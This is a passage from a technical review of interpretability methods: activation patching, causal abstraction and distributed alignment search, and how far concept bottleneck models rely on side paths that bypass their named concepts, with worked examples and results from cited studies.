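Besides pairing an input with unfamiliar concept values, patching can produce activations within a layer that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

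Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others can mislead experimenters. Grant and colleagues construct a small network and shift activations from class B by the average difference between the classes. The network then outputs "A", as expected, but in one of the two cases it does so only through a unit that is inactive for every natural example of either class. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the shift had activated the normal mechanism for "A". Because Grant and colleagues built these examples by hand, the examples show that the problem is possible but not how often it affects trained models.

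A related mistake can occur in denoising. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model lowers that probability and looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the right and wrong answers separately.

One reply is to use activations from real, similar inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes a model too far from activations that could occur. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared random noise with a swapped number in sentences such as "The organization estimates that 50-". The model normally continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one head reduced this to 82.5%, while swapping the number only reduced it to 88.0%.

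Using similar inputs keeps activations natural and the interaction small, but it can also hide part of a mechanism. If the two prompts in the naming task differed only in having the names swapped, noising would leave all four induction heads, including L5H5, out of the top 26. Both prompts would contain a repeated name, so comparing them couldn't reveal the heads that detect one.

Researchers can also check for unnatural states directly. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far a patched activation is from the average natural one, adjusting for the variance of each dimension and the correlations between them. By default, it flags distances above 2 and marks them as a serious concern if the patch also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. For normally distributed activations with d dimensions, however, the typical distance is about √d, or about 28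 for 768 dimensions, so a fixed threshold of 2 would flag almost everything unless the distance is rescaled.

For methods that learn which directions to patch, Grant and colleagues instead propose adding a training penalty when patched activations differ from natural ones with the same concept values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without making the interventions less accurate. They caution that reducing the difference lowers the risk of activating a hidden route but doesn't eliminate that risk.

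### Redundant causes

Patching can also miss a real cause. Mueller uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is removed, so testing one rock at a time suggests that neither mattered. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit the bottle a moment later. The backup heads in the naming task resemble Billy's rock in this variant, because their role becomes visible only when the name movers are disabled.

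Measuring the bypass as a whole avoids part of this problem. If two unnamed routes each carry enough information to identify a cardinal, patching them one at a time reveals neither. Measuring the natural direct effect means changing both routes together while holding the concepts fixed, so the result includes their contribution. Redundancy between the concepts and the bypass is harder to detect, because noising the concepts then has no effect, as in the OR model. Mueller recommends both noising and denoising, and denoising would show that the concepts are sufficient on their own.

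Even patching in both directions can miss a component's role. Suppose three components vote and the majority decides. Noising one leaves two votes for the clean answer, and denoising one provides only a single vote, so neither changes the output. Both indirect effects and the interaction are therefore zero, even though each component has a third of the votes. Patching two components at once would reveal their role, but 112 bird attributes already form 6,216 pairs.

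It is unclear how common such cases are. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown fully redundant causes acting at the same time in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up. Backup is also often incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving about 30% for patching to detect.

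Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a partial overlap in the task of choosing a later year. Disabling one early feed-forward block lowered the model's score by 0.374, and disabling the next lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects.

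## How does causal abstraction differ from mediation?

Patching a model's concept values measures how much the output changes, but it doesn't show what the model computes from those values. Causal abstraction uses the same kind of replacement to test a hypothesis about that computation. Researchers write a simpler causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether the same changes affect both in the same way.

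### Testing a hypothesis about addition

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduced the method with the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Perhaps it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Testing this takes three steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a high-level model, a small causal diagram with named variables. Here they are the three inputs, S and the output.
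2. Choose an alignment, which matches each variable to a part of the network. A certain group of neurons might store S, for example.
3. Perform the same interchange intervention on both models. Each model processes a base input, but the value of S comes from a different source input.

With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the researchers replace S = 3 with S = 9 in the high-level model, which then outputs 9 + 3 = 12. They then copy the aligned neurons' activations from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12. If the neurons store only x, it outputs 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network doesn't use them at all, it still outputs 6.

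Interchange accuracy is the fraction of these interventions for which the two outputs match. A probe might find x + y in neurons that the network never uses, but those neurons would fail this test.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset whose logic has a known tree structure. A model based on BERT, a pretrained language model, got 88% of test cases right, and a recurrent network got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed the tree structure and the recurrent network did not.

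### Exact and approximate abstraction

The general theory comes from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*. An alignment divides the network's variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group that the high-level model ignores. A map τ translates the activations in each group into a value of the matching variable. The high-level model H is an exact abstraction of the network L if

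τ(Lᵢ(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i that has a high-level counterpart. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating first and intervening on the high-level model. Agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, which is why the alignment matters.

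Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers also measure approximate abstraction. They choose how to measure the similarity between results, which interventions to test, and how to summarize the scores. Interchange accuracy gives each intervention a 1 if the two models' outputs match and a 0 if they don't, then averages the scores. If the base and the source are always the same input, this average is how often the two models agree on ordinary inputs.

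The choice of interventions can inflate the score. Suppose the high-level output stays the same in 80% of the tests because the base and source inputs give the variable the same value. A network that solves the task without using the aligned neurons would then score 80%. The accuracy on interventions that should change the output is therefore worth reporting separately.

An accuracy of 90% doesn't mean that 10% of the effect bypasses the concepts, because the mismatches could also come from a wrong high-level model or a wrong alignment.

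### Learning where a variable is

Early work looked for each variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail with a tiny network that computes "p and q". It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1.

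Suppose we align p with h₁ and q with h₂. The base has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source has p = q = 1. Taking p from the source makes p and q both true, so the high-level model outputs "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". But the two neurons are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, swap in the first coordinate from the source and rotate again, the network outputs "true", and the same alignment works for every other pair of base and source inputs.

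Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions for each high-level variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Rotate the activations for a base and a source, swap the dimensions assigned to a variable, and rotate back.
4. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's output and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.
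5. Repeat over many pairs without changing the network's weights.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the search so that it also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model computes whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. The search reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00 on its training data. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60.

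A variable can score perfectly and still be misnamed. In a BERT model, the search found a set of directions that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" (as "taxi" entails "car") with 100% accuracy. A second search inside those directions split them almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The equality variables in the first network did not split this way, so that network had computed the equality relation.

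### Mediation as a three-variable chain

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) treats mediation analysis as a special case of causal abstraction, with a high-level model in which the input affects the mediator and the mediator affects the output. If an abstraction has no direct arrow from the input to the output, the mediator carries the whole effect for every pair of inputs. Finding that the mediator carries the whole effect for one pair doesn't establish such an abstraction, because a bypass may be inactive for those two inputs and active for others.

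Their "direct" and "indirect" effects are the total direct and total indirect effects. Both include the mediated interaction, so their sum can differ from the total effect.

Researchers use mediation analysis to measure how much of an effect passes through the concepts, regardless of what the network does with them. This requires no hypothesis about the network's computation. They use causal abstraction to test whether the network carries out the computation described in a proposed model, so they need to specify that model first.

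Causal abstraction and mediation are closely connected when the high-level output depends only on the concepts. Suppose we fix the concepts at m and run the network on two photographs, a and a'. The high-level output is the same both times, so exact abstraction requires Y(a, m) and Y(a', m) to translate to that same output. If the comparison uses exact probabilities, every controlled direct effect must be zero. If it uses only the final decision, the probabilities can differ as long as the decision stays the same.

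A high-level model can also include the bypass. The OR classifier from earlier has an exact abstraction, "output 1 if either the crest or the side path indicates a cardinal", even though the side path alone can produce the whole effect. Perfect interchange accuracy is therefore evidence against a bypass only if the high-level model leaves the bypass out.

### Perfect accuracy with a bypass

Suppose the bird classifier's third run gives a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.40. The classifier outputs "cardinal" when the probability is above 0.5. The high-level model has one yes-or-no concept, "looks like a cardinal", which is "yes" for the cardinal's concept values and "no" for the sparrow's. Its output equals the value of this concept.

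| Photograph | Concept values from | Probability of "cardinal" | Classifier's answer | High-level answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | sparrow | 0.10 | no | no |
| cardinal | sparrow | 0.30 | no | no |
| sparrow | cardinal | 0.55 | yes | yes |
| cardinal | cardinal | 0.90 | yes | yes |

The answers match in all four runs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. But the natural direct effect is 0.20, a quarter of the total effect. With the cardinal's concepts in place, the side path has a larger effect, 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35.

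The two methods give different results here because they measure the output at different levels of detail. If we score the four answers as 0, 0, 1 and 1 and repeat the mediation analysis, the direct effect is also zero. An auditor who cares only about the decision on these two birds can accept that result. But the match holds only for thresholds from 0.30 up to 0.55. At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier would reject the sparrow photograph with the cardinal's concepts, and the accuracy would fall to 75%. The side path could also determine the answer for a bird whose concepts leave the probability near 0.5.

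Comparing probabilities reveals the bypass without changing the threshold. Suppose the high-level model outputs the probability that the classifier normally gives for each set of concept values, 0.10 for the sparrow's and 0.90 for the cardinal's. Its errors in the two mixed runs are then |0.30 − 0.10| = 0.20 and |0.55 − 0.90| = 0.35, which are the natural and total direct effects, respectively. Approximate abstraction allows this similarity measure, so researchers can get both kinds of result from the same four runs.

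### A tiny bypass with the wrong rule

The opposite disagreement is also possible. Suppose another classifier has two concepts, "has crest" and "has red plumage". It gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.90 if both are present and 0.10 otherwise, and a side path adds 0.01 for any photograph of a cardinal. Cardinals have both features and sparrows have neither. Replacing the sparrow photograph with the cardinal one raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91. The natural direct effect is 0.01, so only about 1% of the response bypasses the concepts.

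A researcher might conclude that the classifier answers "cardinal" if a bird has a crest or red plumage. This rule gives the right answer for every ordinary photograph of the two species, but the classifier requires both features. Swapping only the crest value between species exposes the mistake. A sparrow with the cardinal's crest value has one of the two features, so the rule gives "cardinal" and the classifier doesn't. The same happens for a cardinal with the sparrow's crest value, so the rule fails on every such swap.

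If the researcher swapped both concepts together, the rule would pass every test. When measuring a bypass, it is best to replace the whole concept layer at once, but to test a rule that combines several concepts, researchers also have to replace the concepts separately.

Even separate swaps may not identify a single rule. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that many algorithms can align with the same network.

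### Directions that only seem to carry a concept

A more serious weakness of learned alignments is that they can pick out a part of an activation that the model doesn't normally use for the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that replacing such a part can still change the output as if the concept had changed, because the replacement activates a dormant pathway.

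A small example shows how. Suppose an activation contains three numbers, p, q and r, and the output is r + 2q:

| | p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparrow | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Only r makes the output differ between the birds. The number p differs between them but doesn't affect the output, and q affects the output but never varies.

Suppose a search picks the direction halfway between p and q. Giving the cardinal the sparrow's value along this direction lowers both p and q by 1. The new activation is (0, −1, 1), and the output is 1 − 2 = −1, the same as the sparrow's, so the direction passes the interchange test. Mediation analysis also gives the wrong result, with a direct effect of zero and the entire response attributed to the direction. Patching from the cardinal into the sparrow gives the same wrong result.

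We can expose the problem by setting both p and q to zero in the ordinary runs. The outputs stay at 1 and −1, so the model doesn't need either number to tell the birds apart.

Makelov and colleagues conclude that a successful patch to part of an activation needs further evidence, not that researchers should stop using such patches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

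Part of this dispute is about which directions should be called "illusions". For measuring a bypass, the label matters less than whether the model uses the direction in ordinary runs, and a successful patch isn't enough to determine this.

### Alignment maps that are too flexible

Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Some concepts may have a curved or otherwise non-linear representation that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then align perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

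- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result is less surprising given how much a flexible map can compute. When every input produces a distinct activation, the map can identify the input, compute the value of any variable, and select an activation that leads to the required output. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

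Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the naming task from the GPT-2 circuit study and a high-level model with a single variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave almost perfect alignment at every stage of training. With linear maps, alignment followed the model's ability more closely and approached perfect only at the end of training.

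The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, not that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. Testing on new names, templates or topics is therefore a useful safeguard. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the model represents the concept linearly. Otherwise researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

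Restricting the map to rotations helps but doesn't remove the problem. In their 2023 paper on the search, Geiger and colleagues also ran it on random networks that solved the equality task no better than chance. The search gained no accuracy on small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues extended the objection to linear maps in *Parasite Features* (November 2026). A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Makelov's illusions are a special case in which the separating direction has no effect on the output. More generally, the model may use both directions, but not together.

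One test used a deliberately absurd rule that a sentence with a masculine subject takes "is" and one with a feminine subject takes "are". No competent English model follows this rule, but the researchers could still change which verb Pythia-1B preferred by swapping the subject's "gender" value, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, although the researchers prove that they can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

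The other test used a plausible rule, that Llama 3.1 8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64 = 91, the 7 and the 4 make 11, so there is a carry. If the model follows this rule, replacing that carry value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found directions that controlled the answer in this way.

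Removing the two-dimensional space that the map had found barely changed the model's accuracy on additions, which fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average. The small drop is strong evidence that the model doesn't use this space for carrying, but not proof, because backup components could have compensated for its removal.

The researchers found a second reason for caution when they moved activations around the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For both parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary agreement in number between a subject and its verb, which the model does perform, the two directions could coincide.

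These objections matter much less for a concept bottleneck model, where each concept has its own number, so no search is needed. They matter most for language models in which researchers train directions to control the output. Such training favors directions with a large indirect effect, whether or not the model normally uses them, so an estimate of the bypass based on those directions is likely to be too small. Before relying on such an estimate, researchers should check that removing the directions harms ordinary performance and that the same search fails on a network with random weights.

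### The three methods compared

| | Mediation analysis | Activation patching | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Pairs of inputs and a way to overwrite all the concepts together | Pairs of inputs and a choice of components | Pairs of inputs, a high-level model and an alignment |
| Returns | The size of the effect through the concepts and around them | The effect of each patched component on the output | The share of interventions in which the network matches the high-level model |
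| Misses | What the model computes from the concepts | Components whose role others can fill, and the total bypass unless researchers calculate it | Bypass effects too small to change the compared output, and other high-level models that fit equally well |

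## How much do models with a side path rely on it?

A fixed list of concepts rarely contains everything a model needs for its task. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives an example from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten equally common classes. The example uses eight concepts, including "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all clothes and tops, so they have the same concept values. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots also share the same values. Because the concepts separate the ten classes into only six groups, even a classifier given the true concept values can get at most 60% of the pictures right, while an ordinary network gets 92.7%.

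*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are normally incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a future task will need. Other AI models can suggest and label concepts, but concept models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that an accurate model often needs some information outside its named concepts, and that this is acceptable as long as people can still correct the concepts effectively.

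### Three designs

Debot and Marra describe models with a side path by a single formula. From a photograph x, the model predicts the concepts c and a side-path value z, which may be one number or a long vector. It then predicts the output y from both:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(z|x) × p(y|c, z),

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. In many designs, the photograph determines c and z exactly, so the sum has only one term.

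In a concept residual model, z is a vector with no assigned meaning, and a neural network predicts the output from the concepts and z together.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced concept embedding models in *Concept Embedding Models*. These models compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them in proportion to the concept's predicted probability. Correcting a concept selects one of its two vectors, but both depend on the photograph, so the selected vector can still carry unnamed information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues preferred this design to adding unnamed neurons to the concept layer, which they found made corrections much less effective.

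Hybrid post-hoc bottlenecks start from a network that is already trained. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, fit a simple predictor to the network's concept values and freeze it. They then train a second predictor, the side path, on the network's full activations to supply what the concepts miss, and add the two scores. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of pictures in 100 classes, accuracy was 52% with 170 concepts alone and 68% with the side path added, close to the original network's 70%.

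The model adds the side path's score to the score from the concepts, so correcting a concept changes the total by the same amount with or without the side path. Consistent with this, *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that adding such a side path had no significant effect on how quickly accuracy rose as concepts were corrected.

The side path can still outweigh the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked their models for this and report that the side path changed a prediction only when the concept-based prediction was wrong. They warn that the side path may dominate when the concept list is too limited for the task.

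### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra proposed the Sidechannel Independence Score to measure how often a model would give the same answer without its side path. It compares two ways of running the model. In default mode, the model computes z from the photograph as usual. In bottleneck mode, z comes from a distribution that doesn't depend on the photograph, so only the concepts can carry information about it:

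p(ȳ|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(z) × p(y|c, z)

The distribution p(z) is the average of p(z|x) over the training photographs. A threshold turns the probabilities from both modes into answers, and the score is the fraction of test photographs on which the answers agree. A score of 100% means removing the side path's information never changes an answer. When the side path is a vector, averaging over every stored vector would take too long, so the researchers used the single average vector instead.

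The score is an estimate from a finite test set. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that it differs from the true value by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of test items. For a score of 60% on 1,000 items, setting this limit to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043, so the 95% interval is 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra mistakenly print 58% to 62%, which would require about 4,600 items.

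The same comparison can serve as a training penalty. For each training example, the model maximizes

log p(y|c, x) + α log p(c|x) − βD,

where D is the difference between the output probabilities in the two modes. Total variation distance is one possible choice for D. The first two terms reward correct outputs and correct concepts, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages use of the side path. During this training, the model also learns the z that it uses in bottleneck mode, which is cheaper than averaging and can make that mode more accurate.

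### Reliance on the side path when the concepts suffice

Debot and Marra tested several designs on two datasets. CelebA contains 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task was to predict the labels "male", "young" and "attractive" from other attributes, such as blond hair. Those attributes don't determine the answers. In MNIST-Addition, the model receives pictures of two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The concepts are the identities of the digits, so they determine the answer. All the models passed on each concept as a yes or no, which prevents extra information from leaking through the concept's numerical value.

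Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both datasets. On MNIST-Addition, these included models whose final predictor was a neural network that could have computed the sum from the digits alone. Training for accuracy doesn't require this, because the side path receives the same images and can compute the sum by itself. When trained with the penalty, these models reached high accuracy and hardly used the side path.

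On CelebA, models that relied less on the side path were generally less accurate, but the drop could be small. For a model with a linear final predictor, adding the penalty lowered accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed numbers in the side path when the model was trained without the penalty, and to concepts such as gray hair when it was trained with it.

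The scores with and without the penalty aren't fully comparable. In bottleneck mode, penalized models used a learned z, while the others used an average vector that perhaps no photograph would produce. A model may give strange answers for such a vector, which would lower its score. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from using a learned z instead of an average vector, although the shift in weights is separate evidence that the linear model relied less on its side path.

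### Complete concepts and a predictor that is too simple

The penalty didn't help every model on MNIST-Addition. Those with a linear final predictor were accurate only when they relied on the side path. Debot and Marra explain why using XOR, a task with two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is present.

A linear predictor computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers "yes" if the result is above zero. To solve XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

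| c₁ | c₂ | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | b < 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so no linear predictor solves the task, even though the concepts determine the answer.

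A side path solves it by computing combinations of the concepts. One unnamed neuron can represent "c₁ without c₂" and another "c₂ without c₁". The predictor then outputs "yes" if either neuron is active, and it can give the concepts a weight of zero. The whole effect of any change in the input then bypasses the concept layer, even though the side path contains no information that the concepts lack. The completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, which estimates how much information the side path adds to the concepts, would be perfect for this model.

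In another solution, a single unnamed neuron z represents "both present", and the score is c₁ + c₂ − 2z. If c₁ changes from absent to present while c₂ stays absent, the score rises from 0 to 1 entirely through the concepts. The two models give the same answer to every input, but the bypass for this change is 0% in this model and 100% in the other.

A more capable predictor can solve this problem, though a longer concept list might not. One of the tested models, the Concept Memory Reasoner, applies logical rules to its concepts and uses the side path to choose a rule. The rules it learned were too simple for MNIST-Addition. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of its side path.

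### Changed answers and the size of the effect

The Sidechannel Independence Score and a direct effect are both measured by changing the side path's value, z, while keeping the concepts fixed. A direct effect takes the new z from one other photograph and measures how far the output moves. The score averages over many values of z and counts changed answers.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose half of the test photographs show the sparrow and half the cardinal, and the bird classifier from the earlier four runs answers "cardinal" above 0.5. In bottleneck mode, z comes from either bird with equal probability, so each result is the average of two of those runs:

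| Photograph | Default mode | Bottleneck mode | Answer in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cardinal | 0.90 | (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65 | cardinal |
| sparrow | 0.10 | (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20 | not cardinal |

The score is 100% because no answer changes. Yet 25% of the response bypasses the concepts when the sparrow is the baseline, and 62.5% when the cardinal is. The sparrow's side-path value alone would also have changed the answer for the cardinal, but averaging hides this.

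Conversely, small direct effects can produce a low score near the threshold. Suppose a set of photographs all have the same concept values, and the side path moves the probability to 0.51 for half of them and 0.49 for the rest. In bottleneck mode, they all get 0.50 and the same answer, which matches the default mode's answer for only half of them. The score is 50%, although no direct effect between two of these photographs exceeds 0.02.

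A score of 50% can reflect complete rather than moderate reliance on the side path. If the XOR model gives its concepts no weight, it gives the same answer to every input in bottleneck mode. When the four combinations are equally common, that answer matches the default answer half the time. If 80% of a model's default answers were "yes", a constant "yes" in bottleneck mode would score 80%. Researchers should therefore report how much agreement a constant answer would achieve.

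One advantage of the score is that it needs no pairs of inputs. It is also easy to understand, because it measures how often an answer would change. If researchers also record the probabilities for individual values of z, they can calculate the size of the effect from the same runs.

### Dropping the side path during training

CREAM, the model from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, has a side path with one number per class. Its designers also specify which concepts may directly affect each class. For example, "T-shirt" depends directly on "tops" but not on "shoes". During training, the model drops the entire side path with probability p, so it must also learn to predict from the concepts alone.

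The researchers measure reliance by how much the concepts and the side path each reduce the prediction error. For each one, they average the reduction from adding it first and from adding it after the other. The concepts' share of the total reduction is the concept channel importance. The researchers also shuffle the concept values or the side-path values among test pictures and record how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses.

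| Dataset | Accuracy without side path | Accuracy with side path | Concept channel importance | Loss from shuffling concepts | Loss from shuffling side path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 concepts | 57.1% | 92.4% | 0.80 | 59 | 35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 11 concepts | 92.3% | 92.4% | 0.94 | 72 | 3 |
| Birds | 71.1% | 72.9% | 0.96 | 72 | 1 |
| CelebA (smiling) | 80.7% | 80.9% | 0.92 | 30 | 1 |

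The longer Fashion-MNIST list adds three concepts that describe the season in which people wear an item. These make the list complete, so the side path has little left to contribute. With the shorter list, the side path behaves as designers want, with values that vary strongly for classes the concepts can't separate, such as T-shirts and shirts, and stay nearly constant for trousers and dresses.

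Even an importance of 0.80 can understate how much the model relies on the side path. Shuffling the side path's values on the shorter list lowers accuracy by 35 points, to roughly what the concepts achieve alone. The measure splits any interaction evenly between the two paths, so it doesn't show whether one gates the other or can replace it. It also counts only improvements in accuracy, so a side path that changed many outputs without improving them would have a large direct effect but little importance.

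With almost no dropping during training, the concepts' importance fell below 0.5, the researchers' recommended minimum. They suggest p ≈ 0.8 as a default. A minimum of 0.5 only requires the concepts to contribute as much as the side path, which is a low standard for an auditor who wants to rely on them.

Growing reliance on the side path doesn't show up in accuracy. On the bird dataset, the researchers removed up to 55% of the concepts with almost no loss of accuracy, because the side path made up for them. With p = 0.1, the importance of the concepts fell below 0.5 once about 40% of them had been removed. With p = 0.8, it stayed above 0.5 even after about 90% had been removed.

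In Debot and Marra's tests on CelebA, this kind of dropping raised their score only as far as was possible without losing accuracy. Their own penalty raised it further. This is probably because dropping the side path trains the model to predict from the concepts alone, but doesn't discourage it from using the side path whenever it is available.

### Letting a correction update the side path

In CREAM, the side path stays the same when someone corrects a concept. Marcou and colleagues designed Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models (October 2026) so that a correction can change both. For each photograph, the model predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits of the concepts and of a set of unnamed residual variables. The distribution includes covariances, which describe how the variables tend to move together. When someone corrects all the concepts, the expected residual becomes

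μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (corrected concepts − μ꜀),

where μᵣ and μ꜀ are the predicted means, Σᵣ꜀ contains the covariances between residual and concepts, and Σ꜀꜀ those among the concepts. With one concept and one residual variable, a covariance of 0.5 and a concept variance of 1, lowering the concept by 1 lowers the residual by 0.5. Training also includes a loss for wrong answers after all the concepts have their true values.

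Marcou and colleagues reduced the bird dataset's list from 112 concepts to 22. Their model with a residual identified the correct species 68.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the same kind of model without one. Correcting all 22 concepts raised its accuracy above 90%. A linear classifier given only the true values of those concepts reached 84.9%, so the residual still contributed after the corrections. On a dataset of 50 animal classes, with only 9 of 85 concepts kept, the residual raised accuracy from 68.4% to 91.8%.

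The additional training loss mattered most when the residual was large. With 500 residual variables and no additional loss, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy. With the loss, corrections worked about as well with 500 variables as with 20. The main comparisons vary the loss and the size of the residual but keep the coupling between residual and concepts, so they don't show how much the coupling helps.

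The coupling changes how the effect divides into direct and indirect parts. In the earlier example, the score is 2 × crest + 3 × s, and 60% of the response bypasses the crest if s stays fixed. If setting the cardinal's crest to 0 also lowers s by 0.5, the score falls from 5 to 1.5, and the bypass appears to be only 30%. The model's outputs for the two ordinary photographs are the same with or without the coupling, and s is still unnamed.

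The side path has become a second mediator that responds to the concepts. We can separate its contribution by making the correction once with s frozen and once with s free to respond:

| Part of the total effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Through the crest value alone | 2 |
| Through s, in response to the crest | 1.5 |
| Through s, independently of the crest | 1.5 |

Someone who corrects the crest gets the combined effect of 3.5. An auditor who wants to know how much the named value itself contributes to the score needs the smaller effect of 2. A reported "indirect effect" could be either number, so researchers should state whether they froze the residual.

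In an ordinary run, the model predicts the distribution of both the concepts and the residual from the photograph. The concepts affect the residual only when someone corrects them. A correction sets a concept to a standard high or low value, so confirming a concept that was already right can still change the residual. A mediation analysis should insert the concept logits from the baseline run instead of these standard values.

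The coupling between concepts and residual may also be weak in practice. Marcou and colleagues point out that the two can vary together across photographs because their predicted means do, even when their covariance for any single photograph is close to zero. Correcting a concept would then hardly change the residual, and the bypass would be nearly as large as with a fixed side path.

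## Can unnamed information travel inside the concept values?

A strict concept bottleneck model has a natural direct effect of zero, no matter how much unnamed information leaks through its concept values. Detecting leakage therefore requires other methods, which examine what the values contain.

### Two scores that separate cats from dogs

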